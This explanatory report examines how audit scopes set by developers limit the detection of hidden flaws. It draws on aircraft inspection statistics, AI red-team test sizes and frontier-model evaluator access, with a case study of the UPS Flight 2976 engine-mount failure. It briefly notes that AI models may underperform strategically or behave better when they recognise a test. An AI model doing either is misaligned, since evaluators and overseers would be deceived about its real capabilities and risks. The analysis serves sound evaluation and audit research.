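# How Audit Scopes Set by Developers Limit the Detection of Hidden Failures

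## What an audit scope is and who sets it

An audit is an organised check of a product, a system or a company against a set of requirements. Its scope defines which parts, methods, dates, questions and information the check covers, and what the auditor may report. Aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and AI systems all undergo audits or inspections, and the company that designs, builds or runs the system usually has a large part in setting the scope. Even a careful auditor is unlikely to find a flaw outside the scope, so an audit that reports no flaws is informative only about what the scope covered.

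### Audits, inspections and evaluations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies whose definitions are widely used. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, such as a law or a company's own policy. An organisation can audit itself (a first-party audit). Customers and others with an interest in the organisation can also audit it (second-party), as can certification bodies and regulators (third-party).

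An inspection is usually narrower than an audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines inspection in its lexicon of technical terms as examining an item and deciding whether it conforms to requirements. According to a note in the entry, a contract can limit the inspection to the examination, in which case the inspector doesn't decide whether the item conforms.

People who test AI systems speak more often of evaluations than audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or the organisation behind it. An audit must also give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. For the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, the paper's definition of an audit requires outside auditors with deep access to non-public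 information. No such audits existed by the end of 2025, though the paper counts a few recent reviews as early examples. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has been careful about the same distinction. Its post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots of evaluation procedures, without formal arrangements or access commitments.

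### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a flaw that does not show in normal operation or in the checks that people make. Sometimes nobody knows about the flaw. For example, a fatigue crack can grow unnoticed inside a wing fitting as the part bears the same load again and again. In other cases somebody conceals the flaw, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites that scandal as an example of how people can engineer the result of a known test.

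AI complicates the distinction because a model may behave differently when tested, even if no one arranged for it to. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of strategic underperformance to become more likely as models grow more capable.

An auditor is much better placed to find a flaw that nobody knows about than one the company is concealing. The developer's engineers also want to find an unknown flaw and can help, whereas people who are concealing a flaw may also be choosing what the auditor sees. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues apply this distinction to AI with four levels of assurance. They say an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. However, a narrow scope can hide a flaw without any bad faith, and much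 of the evidence from engineering concerns flaws that nobody was concealing.

### Non-destructive testing

Non-destructive testing means examining a material or component without damaging it. Sawing an aircraft fitting in half could reveal a crack, but it would also destroy the fitting. IEEE's *Nondestructive testing* dates the field to the early twentieth century, when inspectors began to take radiographs of welds. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's page *Other non-destructive testing*, hundreds of methods now exist, though a handful are far more common than the rest.

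In ultrasonic testing, the inspector sends sound into the part and measures how far it travels before an edge reflects it. According to R&D World, a distance shorter than the material's thickness points to a defect inside. Radiography uses X-rays or gamma rays to make an image of the interior. In eddy-current testing, the inspector applies a magnetic field to a conducting part and looks for changes in the currents it induces. Magnetic-particle inspection uses iron filings, which gather at flaws in a magnetised surface. Liquid penetrant is a dye that seeps into open cracks.

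These methods suit different types of defects. Matsusada's *What is Non-Destructive Testing?* matches radiography and ultrasound to internal defects, eddy currents and magnetic particles to surface defects, and penetrant only to defects that open onto the surface. Even a suitable method used in the right place finds a flaw of a given size only some of the time. Engineers call the chance of finding it the probability of detection.

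### Language models

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that the developer adjusts during training and that largely determine how the model responds. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Its training data are the text and other examples the developer uses to set the weights.

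An API (application programming interface) lets an outsider's software send inputs to the model and receive outputs. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the outsider normally can't see them, the activations, or the training data. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models have only this kind of access, although a few get deeper access.

### The five choices that make up a scope

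ISO defines audit scope as the "extent and boundaries of an audit", which generally includes the locations, units, activities and processes that the auditors will cover, plus the time period. The same guidelines have separate clauses for methods, access to information and distribution of the report. Any of these choices can leave a flaw undetected, so it makes sense to consider coverage, time period, methods, access and distribution together when asking what an audit could have found.

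Part of setting an audit's scope is deciding which parts of a system or organisation the audit covers. For an aircraft, this is a list of structures and components. For an AI company, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) distinguishes the model, the technical systems around it (access controls, logging, monitoring) and the governance above both. A check on one layer can miss a failure in another. For example, testing a model's behaviour does not protect its weights from theft. Documented governance can also look sound while controls fail, as at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

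Choosing a test method means assuming what kind of flaw to expect. A penetrant test, for example, can detect a crack only if it reaches the surface. Similarly, a fixed list of questions can reveal a language model's bad behaviour only if at least one of the questions triggers it.

The dates and versions an audit covers limit how long its result stays valid. In *Appendix H to Part 25*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers of large aircraft to state a "limit of validity", the number of flights or flight hours for which their engineering data support the structural maintenance programme. Until the manufacturer has completed full-scale fatigue testing and the FAA has approved the limit, no aircraft of the type may exceed half the flight cycles that the test airframe has accumulated. AI evaluators have no comparable margin. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment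 Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the center's conclusion that a reliable judgement of the launched model would need experiments on the final version and fine-tuning (further training) by the evaluators themselves.

In Gomez and colleagues' scheme, the auditor's access to information can range from organisation charts and policies, through internal reports and staff interviews, to logs and source code. The last choice in setting a scope is what the auditor may report and to whom.

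In this invented example, each choice about an inspection's scope could cause it to miss the same flaw. A four-millimetre crack lies inside the rear metal fitting that joins an airliner's wing to its body. The inspection programme covers the front fittings but not the rear one, so nobody looks there. If the programme covered the rear fitting but prescribed penetrant dye, the inspection would still miss the crack, because the dye can't seep into a crack that doesn't reach the surface. Ultrasound would detect it, but the programme schedules the first ultrasonic inspection at 20,000 flights and this aircraft has made 12,000. If that inspection came earlier, the inspector would see an echo, but without the manufacturer's drawings she would mistake it for the wall of a drilled channel. With the drawings she would recognise the crack, but her contract has her report only cracks longer than five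 millimetres, so the airline would still receive a clean result.

### Who makes the choices

For an aircraft, most of the choices start with the manufacturer, which sets the parts, dates and methods of inspection and supplies some of the information. Each type of aircraft needs a design approval from the FAA. The FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* calls the company that has this approval the "design approval holder". Under the FAA's appendix, the applicant for the approval must write an inspection programme that gives the "frequency and extent" of the inspections necessary to keep the aircraft airworthy. The applicant also supplies details for special techniques such as ultrasonic testing, and diagrams of the plates that inspectors remove to reach the structure.

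The FAA reviews the inspection scope that the manufacturer drafts. *Instructions for Continued Airworthiness Responsibilities, Requirements, and Contents* (2010), an FAA order to its own staff, has them approve the airworthiness limitations section, which contains the mandatory structural inspections, and decide whether the rest of the instructions are acceptable. They may delegate findings of acceptability to authorised individuals or organisations. Mechanics then have little discretion, because the FAA's *Airworthiness limitations* (2006) requires anyone who performs an inspection listed in that section to follow it or an FAA-approved alternative. The FAA can reject the manufacturer's draft, but a missing item is probably harder to notice than a wrong one.

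In other industries, the central document is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The operator usually writes it. In Britain, for example, the company that runs an offshore oil platform or a licensed nuclear site prepares the case, and a government regulator assesses it. The operator therefore makes the first decision about where the system ends and which hazards the case covers.

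Outside assessment of AI companies is largely voluntary, and developers who share non-public information with an evaluator generally do so under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. Internal audits also follow a plan set inside the company. In the standard model that Gomez and colleagues describe, the head of internal audit proposes the plan and the board approves it. Researchers without a contract can choose their own questions, but they can test only what the developer's public product or API allows.

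The terms of the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) are public in some detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. None of them had the right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact non-public information about itself and could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving such information for publication.

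### Why developers usually set the scope

Developers have good reason to want this role because they know the design. The FAA recommends basing inspection programmes for aircraft components on certification tests, analyses and any available service experience, and the company that designed a part has the tests and analyses before anyone else. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point about AI, where outside teams' lack of knowledge about a company's proprietary systems limits their ability to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper. An outsider who set the scope without such knowledge could easily audit the wrong parts.

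Limited resources are another reason to restrict an audit's scope, since no audit can examine everything. Checks on AI models need scarce specialists and can delay releases at companies that put out major models about every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. The developer bears much of this burden even when the evaluator charges nothing. METR, for example, accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them, and their employees spend time on its assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear burdens that their competitors avoid.

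Developers are also responsible for the result. The FAA holds the design approval holder responsible for providing enough information to keep the aircraft airworthy, and requires it to report failures, malfunctions and defects. It would be odd to give a company these duties but no say in the inspections. However, legal liability gives a company a reason both to look for flaws and to avoid an outsider's written record of them.

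The case for secrecy is strongest where disclosure would be dangerous. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and details of those safeguards can help people get around them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs to keep a competitive advantage. Neither concern seems enough to rule out deep access because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

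They also describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. A limit set under this pressure can look the same to outsiders as one that protects a real secret, and a confidential contract leaves them little means of telling the two apart.

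## What a clean result proves

Narrowing an audit's scope has the same effect on what a clean result proves, whatever the developer's reason. Calculating the size of that effect requires both the chance that a flaw lies within the scope and the chance that the audit would detect it there. Engineers can measure the detection rate in trials, but the chance that a flaw is in scope is much harder to measure because nobody knows where the undiscovered flaws are.

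### Measuring the probability of detection

Two inspections of the same crack can produce different signals. *Probability of Detection Curves*, a guide from the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ, attributes this to very small variations in set-up and calibration. Engineers therefore estimate the probability of detection by running trials on specimens with known flaws. The usual guide to these trials is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. ASTM's current *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) still refers to it.

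Technicians first make specimens that resemble the real parts in shape, material and surface finish. To produce a fatigue crack, they cut a small starter notch, load the specimen thousands of times until a crack grows from the notch, and then machine the notch away. The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flawed sites when the method gives only a hit or a miss, and at least three times as many sites without flaws, so that inspectors can't score well by guessing. Inspectors then examine the specimens under normal working conditions. The inspectors should be chosen at random from the people who do the job, because testing only the best one would make the method look better than it is. The aim is to learn "the largest crack the system can miss", rather than the smallest it can find.

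Analysts then fit a curve to the hits and misses. A common choice is the log-odds (or logit) formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a

Here p is the probability of detecting a flaw of size a, and the analysts choose the constants β₀ and β₁ that make the trial's results most likely. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁a))

which rises in an S-shape from near 0 for tiny flaws to near 1 for large ones. Suppose a trial gave β₀ = −4 and β₁ = 2 per millimetre. Inspectors would then find 12% of one-millimetre cracks, 50% of two-millimetre cracks and 90% of cracks 3.1 millimetres long.

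Engineers call the last of these sizes a90. It is an estimate, and another trial with different specimens would give a slightly different figure. For safety, engineers use a larger size, a90/95, calculated so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar trials. This is what they mean by a flaw size found 90% of the time with 95% confidence. Even at that size, inspectors could miss as many as one crack in ten. The figure also depends on the analysts' choices. In one of the Department of Defense's worked examples, a90/95 is 0.197 inches (5.0 millimetres) if the formula uses the crack's size and 0.211 inches (5.3 millimetres) if it uses the logarithm of the size. The handbook warns against trying different formulas in search of the smallest answer.

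A probability of detection curve is valid only for conditions like those of the trial that produced it, but people often apply it more widely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports in *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves* that users have quoted a curve from one thickness of material for a range of thicknesses, and applied curves for pipes to flat plates. Guidelines from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group advise readers of published curves to check the trial's own scope, or "system boundary", meaning which parts of the inspection process it examined.

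### The coverage ceiling

All of this assumes that the inspector looks where the flaw is. Let c be the coverage, the share of possible locations that the scope includes, and suppose for now that a flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. If the flaw lies within the scope, each inspection misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inspections all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding the flaw is therefore

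c × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of finding the flaw can't exceed the coverage, c, however many inspections take place. With coverage of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.9, one inspection has a 0.54 chance of finding the flaw. Two raise it to 0.594 and three to 0.599, and further inspections add almost nothing. Extending coverage to 0.7 would do more than any number of repeats, because a single inspection would then have a 0.63 chance. Even a poorer method, with a detection probability of 0.7, would do better than the repeats if it covered everything.

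The same arithmetic guides searches for lost ships and aircraft. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) gives the general version. Planners divide the search area into cells, multiply the probability that the object is in each cell by the probability that the search would detect it there, and add up the results to get the probability of finding it. An unsearched cell adds nothing to the total. The formula for coverage is the special case in which every cell is equally likely to contain the object and searchers give each one either the same attention or none.

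### What to believe after a clean inspection

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flaw exists after an inspection finds nothing. If 100 of 1,000 aircraft have a crack, each aircraft has a 10% chance of being cracked before inspection. An inspection with 60% coverage that detects 90% of the cracks in the areas it covers would find 54 of them. Assuming no false alarms, the other 46 cracked aircraft would pass along with the 900 sound ones, so 4.9% of the 946 aircraft with a clean result would have a crack. With full coverage, the inspection would find 90 cracks and miss 10, so 1.1% of the 910 aircraft with a clean result would have a crack.

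In symbols, if π is the prior probability of a flaw and D the overall chance of finding one that exists, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − D) / (1 − πD)

Perfect inspections of the same 60% would still leave 40 cracked aircraft among 940, or 4.3%. A clean result also changes where the remaining risk lies. The share of undetected cracks outside the scope rises from 40% before the first inspection to 87% after it (40 of the remaining 46). The best place for a second inspection is therefore usually outside the first one's scope.

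It also matters how common defects were before the inspection, because when they are rare, even a poor inspection can look excellent. The Department of Defense gives the example of 10,000 parts, 30 of them defective, and an inspection that detects 90% of defects and raises false alarms on 10% of sound parts. It passes 8,976 parts, of which only three are defective, so 99.97% of the parts that pass are sound. But if a coin toss decided which parts passed, about 99.7% of them would still be sound, because so few were defective to begin with. A better measure is how much the inspection lowers the defect rate among the parts that pass. This inspection lowers it from 30 per 10,000 to about three, while the coin toss leaves it at 30.

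### Effective coverage

Flaws are rarely equally likely everywhere, and a developer leaves out of the scope the parts it believes to be safe. If it is right, few flaws lie outside the scope, and the inspection does better than its coverage suggests. If it is wrong, the mistake that led it to exclude a part may also cause that part to fail. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on the effective coverage, which is the probability that an existing flaw lies within the scope.

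Suppose a manufacturer calculates the loads on ten fittings and concludes that four carry very little. It makes those four thinner and leaves them out of the inspection programme, so inspections cover 60% of the fittings. If the calculation is correct, cracks are rare and nearly all appear in the six heavily loaded fittings. But if it underestimates the loads on the thin fittings, those crack first, and inspectors don't check them.

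The table uses invented figures for 1,000 aircraft designs whose makers all worked this way. The calculation is correct for 800 designs, and 5% of these develop a crack, nearly always within the scope. The calculation is wrong for the other 200 designs. Of these, 30% develop a crack, and nine in ten of the cracks lie outside the scope.

| | Calculation correct | Calculation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
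| Designs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Designs with a crack | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cracks within the scope | 38 | 6 | 44 |

The programme covers 60% of the fittings and the calculation is right four times out of five, but effective coverage is only 44% because the wrong calculations cause a disproportionate share of the cracks. With a detection probability of 0.9, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a crack from 10% to 6.3%, compared with 4.9% when cracks were spread evenly. For a design with a wrong calculation, the chance falls only from 30% to 28%.

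The manufacturer also can't tell from clean results which calculations are wrong. In this example, a clean inspection slightly raises the probability that the calculation is wrong, from 20% to 20.3%, because inspections in the wrong place come back clean a little more often. A manufacturer could collect clean results for years without testing the belief it used to set the scope. Inspecting even a few randomly chosen fittings from those excluded would test that belief directly.

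### Zero failures in AI tests

Testers of language models cannot test every possible prompt, so they usually send the model a sample and count the bad responses. If the model fails on a fraction f of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for interpreting reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

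Finding no failures in 3,000 random prompts therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means a model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the true rate is lower isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on the prior, as it did for the aircraft. In a product that handles ten million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures daily.

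*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test sets. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, 59% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, it would do so only 0.5% of the time. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. That seems fairer than dismissing clean results altogether.

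The bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, zero failures place no limit on the failure rate in deployment, since the failures could all come from a type of request that users often make but the test almost never includes. If 1% of real requests are of a type the test left out, the model might fail on all of them, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Because of this coverage ceiling, sending more prompts of the types already tested can't bring the bound below 1%.

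Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with about 9,000 real user queries to see how far tests differ from real use. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the queries came from ordinary use, and a test that imitates attackers doesn't need to resemble ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be more informative, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

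Test prompts are also often not independent, because authors write many variants of one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.34%.

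Repeating the same prompts does not replace testing new ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test that ran each prompt three times on each of several models. About 82% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a small subset produced most of the failures. Three runs are too few to show that a model handles even one prompt reliably, since a model that fails on it one time in five would pass all three about half the time. More runs would fix that, but they would not show how the model responds to prompts outside the test.

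Some published results don't allow the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported and notes that a figure of 0%, given without a number of trials or a rounding rule, doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

Skilled testers who adapt their attacks to the model's answers can learn more from fewer attempts, but a clean result from them needs a different calculation. Kaur counts a hundred linked prompts in one campaign as a single trial because each prompt depends on the last. To interpret the result, the testers need to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and how often it produces an apparent failure in an acceptable model. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single clean campaign lowers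 a 10% prior probability that the tested model has the behaviour to about 1.2%. If the procedure instead produces apparent failures in acceptable models 85% of the time, the same result lowers the probability only to 6.9%. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a measured rate would be too optimistic for a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

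### Repeated inspections and human error

The formula for repeated inspections assumes that each one has an independent chance of finding the flaw. That holds if a detection probability of 0.9 means that inspectors find any given crack nine times out of ten and miss it only through occasional lapses. But it could also mean that they find the same nine cracks out of ten every time and never find the tenth, perhaps because it lies at an angle that reflects no sound back to the probe. In that case, the second and third inspections add nothing, and the chance of detection with 60% coverage stays at 0.54.

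The Department of Defense calls it a misconception that repeated inspections improve detection. If five people look at one apple from a barrel and agree that it is red, they have learned no more about the rest of the barrel than the first person did. Likewise, a trial can't make up for a shortage of specimens by inspecting the same ones again. But the claim seems too strong as a rule for finding flaws, since a second inspector can catch what the first missed. Whether repetition helps depends on whether the inspectors miss flaws for the same reason.

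The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much a shared cause of failure can weaken the evidence from a clean result. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with two flight recorders, each fitted with an acoustic beacon. Ships listened for the beacons for a month and heard nothing, and the next search went to an area they hadn't covered. Stone and colleagues later calculated that the ships had a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon within range if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 72% if the crash would destroy both or neither. The wreckage lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, but apparently neither beacon worked, so listening there again would have been useless, however good the equipment. Searchers found the wreckage only in April 2011, with the help of probability maps from Stone's team.

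A shared belief can have the same effect as a shared technical fault. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a crack at the Palisades reactor that grew for 12 years. The crack was visible in the recorded data, but analysts discounted the possibility of cracking on the inner surface and compared each new scan only with the previous one.

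Other errors come from working conditions. Long hours in a cramped, noisy space may have contributed when analysts missed a flaw at the Shearon Harris plant in 2012. A detection trial can include ordinary inspectors and procedures, but it probably can't reproduce the monotony of examining sound parts for years, because up to a quarter of the sites in a trial contain flaws.

Sanquist and Harrison recommend that two analysts read the same data without seeing each other's conclusions. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested whether people make less effort when they know somebody else is checking, and found no sign of it. Inspectors who expected a colleague to repeat their work tried as hard as those working alone, and checkers who heard that their predecessor was more experienced did better. Participants using an automated aid, however, accepted some of its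 errors and rejected some of its correct readings, so counting a person and an aid as two independent inspections would overstate the chance of finding a flaw.

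## How a manufacturer's classification decides which parts are inspected

A manufacturer decides how closely mechanics will inspect a part largely by judging what would happen if the part broke. If that judgement is wrong, the inspections can miss many failures even when mechanics do everything the programme requires. The best-documented recent example is UPS Flight 2976, a cargo aircraft that crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, killing 15 people.

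### The crash and the engine mount

The aircraft was an MD-11F, the freighter version of a three-engine airliner designed by McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997. As it lifted its nose to take off for Honolulu, the left engine broke away from the wing with its pylon, the structure that holds the engine under the wing. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet (9 metres), then hit buildings beyond the runway. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

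The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet named a probable cause. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* described the NTSB's investigation as still under way in November 2026. The NTSB (2026) said in May that it hoped to finish within a year. So far it has published two interim reports and a large public docket of evidence, and it held a two-day hearing in May 2026.

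According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, each engine pylon hangs from the wing by a forward mount, a link that transmits thrust, and an aft mount. The aft mount consists of two separate fittings bolted together, each with a thick metal loop called a lug. The two lugs stand one behind the other and hold a single spherical bearing, which is a ball inside a steel collar called the race. A bolt through the bearing joins the lugs to a bracket under the wing. The ball can turn slightly inside the race, so the pylon can move a little in flight and the load spreads evenly across the lugs.

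Investigators found that both lugs had fatigue cracks and had broken, and that the race had split into a front and a back piece. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way around the edge of a groove on the race's inner surface and made up about 75% of the fracture. In an animation the NTSB showed at the hearing, the race cracks first, then the lugs crack and break.

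### Principal structural elements

US design rules single out "principal structural elements", the parts that carry a significant share of flight or ground loads and whose failure from fatigue could be catastrophic. The manufacturer must analyse how much damage these parts can tolerate. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports FAA testimony that inspections or life limits then deal with cracks before they become critical. These inspections go into the mandatory airworthiness limitations. A part outside this class may still come under a general visual check of the surrounding area, but the manufacturer doesn't have to work out how fast a crack in it would grow or choose a test that could detect one.

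Rohr, the company that supplied the MD-11's pylons, did this analysis during the aircraft's development. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which draws on the docket, reports that Rohr classed the lugs, but not the spherical bearings, as principal structural elements. Boeing gave the same account in its testimony. A former Boeing safety engineer writing for AVweb says the lugs were only secondary items, which contradicts both the docket and Boeing's testimony.

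Rohr seems to have classified the bearing by the immediate effect of its failure, without allowing for the damage a broken bearing could do to the lugs over thousands of flights. There is some logic to distinguishing the bearing from the lugs, because when a race breaks, the lugs still hold the bolt and the engine stays on. An FAA witness agreed at the hearing that bearing failure doesn't directly break the lugs, but said it could reduce their resistance to fatigue, and that the bearing should therefore count as a principal structural element.

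Losing a pylon was known to be dangerous. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, the type from which McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died in the crash, which investigators blamed on improper maintenance. Yet Boeing officials testified that the MD-11's designers had not considered a complete separation of the pylon from the wing, according to Flying Magazine's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (2026). They had concentrated on preventing fuel spills in emergency landings.

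### Boeing's judgement in 2007

The first evidence against the classification came in 2002, when an operator told Boeing that a bearing race had broken in half on an aircraft with 8,515 flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). The forward lug had bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 millimetres) between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the whole aft mount structure at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the incident through its continued operational safety process, in which an internal board reviews problems and the company reports them to the FAA. Boeing no longer has the analysis it did at the time.

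In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's MD-11, which had made only 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to smooth out, so Boeing again recommended replacing the whole structure. This time Boeing's safety board reviewed the incident, and Boeing told the FAA that it was "not a safety issue" because failure of the bearing would not cause the lug joint to fail. According to Aviation Week, Boeing argued that a lug crack would hardly grow and that if one lug did fail, the other would hold. Boeing also expected mechanics to notice any damage, because they alternated between two kinds of visual inspection, each done every 60 months, and so looked at the mount every 30 months.

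Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that engineers had expected one lug to break visibly while the other carried the load. That reasoning would be sound if the lugs failed independently, but they share a bearing, and a broken race can change the load on both. NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) quotes her as saying that what happened differed from what people had understood. On Flight 2976, fatigue had weakened both lugs, and both broke.

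The argument about visual inspections depended on how operators scheduled them. UPS required each kind every 72 months, and its records show that mechanics last completed both on the same day, 28 October 2021. By the time of the crash, they had not inspected the mount for four years, although Boeing had counted on an inspection every two and a half years. Mechanics lubricated the bearings 17 days before the crash, but the maintenance programme treated lubrication and inspection as separate tasks.

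Violette also said that information about an actual crack in the lug never reached the process Boeing shared with the FAA, and that the decision might have been different if it had. This is hard to reconcile with Boeing's reference to a lug crack analysis in its explanation to the FAA, unless FAA staff thought the crack was hypothetical. Scott Hirsch, a senior director of fleet operations at Boeing, testified that he didn't understand how his predecessors had decided which incidents to report, and that all the incidents that led to the later service letter would be reportable now.

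### What the service letters told operators

A manufacturer generally uses service bulletins and alert service bulletins to warn airlines about notable or critical safety issues, and service letters to give them information. Airlines don't have to follow the advice in a service letter. The FAA can make an inspection compulsory on aircraft already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, but it issued none about these bearings before the crash.

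Boeing chose to issue a service letter, which it sent to operators in May 2008. The letter recommended a bearing that Boeing had redesigned without the groove where the cracks formed. It described one incident, did not mention the cracked lug, and advised that existing inspections were sufficient to detect a complete failure of the race. Within nine months Boeing had received three more reports of bearing problems, including one in which the lugs had bent 0.027 inches (0.7 millimetres) apart. Its revised letter of February 2011 covered four race failures on three aircraft but again did not mention any damage to the lugs. In both letters, Boeing told operators that the problem did not threaten the safety of flight.

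The 2011 letter also left many old bearings in place. Boeing recommended the new design when an operator found a bearing unfit for use, but it did not prohibit installing another of the old type. The bearing on the accident aircraft appears to have been the old design.

Both letters relied on mechanics seeing the damage. An undamaged race sits flush with the outer faces of the lugs. If it splits completely, the two pieces can slide apart and stick out, and the updated maintenance manual included a check for this. But a race that is cracked on its inner surface and still whole does not stick out, and the bracket under the wing largely hides the bearing from view. Mechanics must therefore have almost no chance of detecting a crack before the race splits, however often they look.

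UPS argues that inspectors can miss even a split race. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026) reports that, according to UPS, the aircraft's records show no movement of the race and hearing testimony established that bearings can fail without visible movement. UPS said at the hearing that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure, according to Z93 Country (2026), a local radio station, but the NTSB's chair cut the discussion short as speculative. UPS's argument goes too far as a general claim, because operators had already found ten broken races that had moved out of position on other MD-11s.

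### The inspection UPS did not adopt

After the crash, Boeing and UPS disagreed about who should have added the check for a protruding race to routine maintenance. Boeing had added the procedure to the maintenance manual, which tells mechanics how to do a task, but not to the maintenance planning document, which operators use to decide which tasks to schedule and when. UPS reviewed both letters and adopted the changes to the manual after the first, but did not change its maintenance programme.

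In its submission to the NTSB, Boeing pointed out that it had recommended enhanced inspections and that operators are responsible for maintaining their aircraft and developing their own programmes. It said it had judged the bearing problem on the information available in 2008. UPS replied that it had followed every required programme and relied on Boeing's assurance that the problem was not a safety matter. UPS took the unchanged planning document as confirmation that no extra task was needed. David Springer, a senior UPS engineer, testified that Boeing's letters had made the problem sound "almost benign".

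Chris Hentz, vice president of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained the aircraft, said that UPS had required mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. One of the company's mechanics told investigators that he had never heard of the 2011 letter, according to transcripts reported by Insurance Journal (2026). Hentz and UPS both pointed out an inconsistency in Boeing's advice. Boeing had written in a single letter that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient and that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026).

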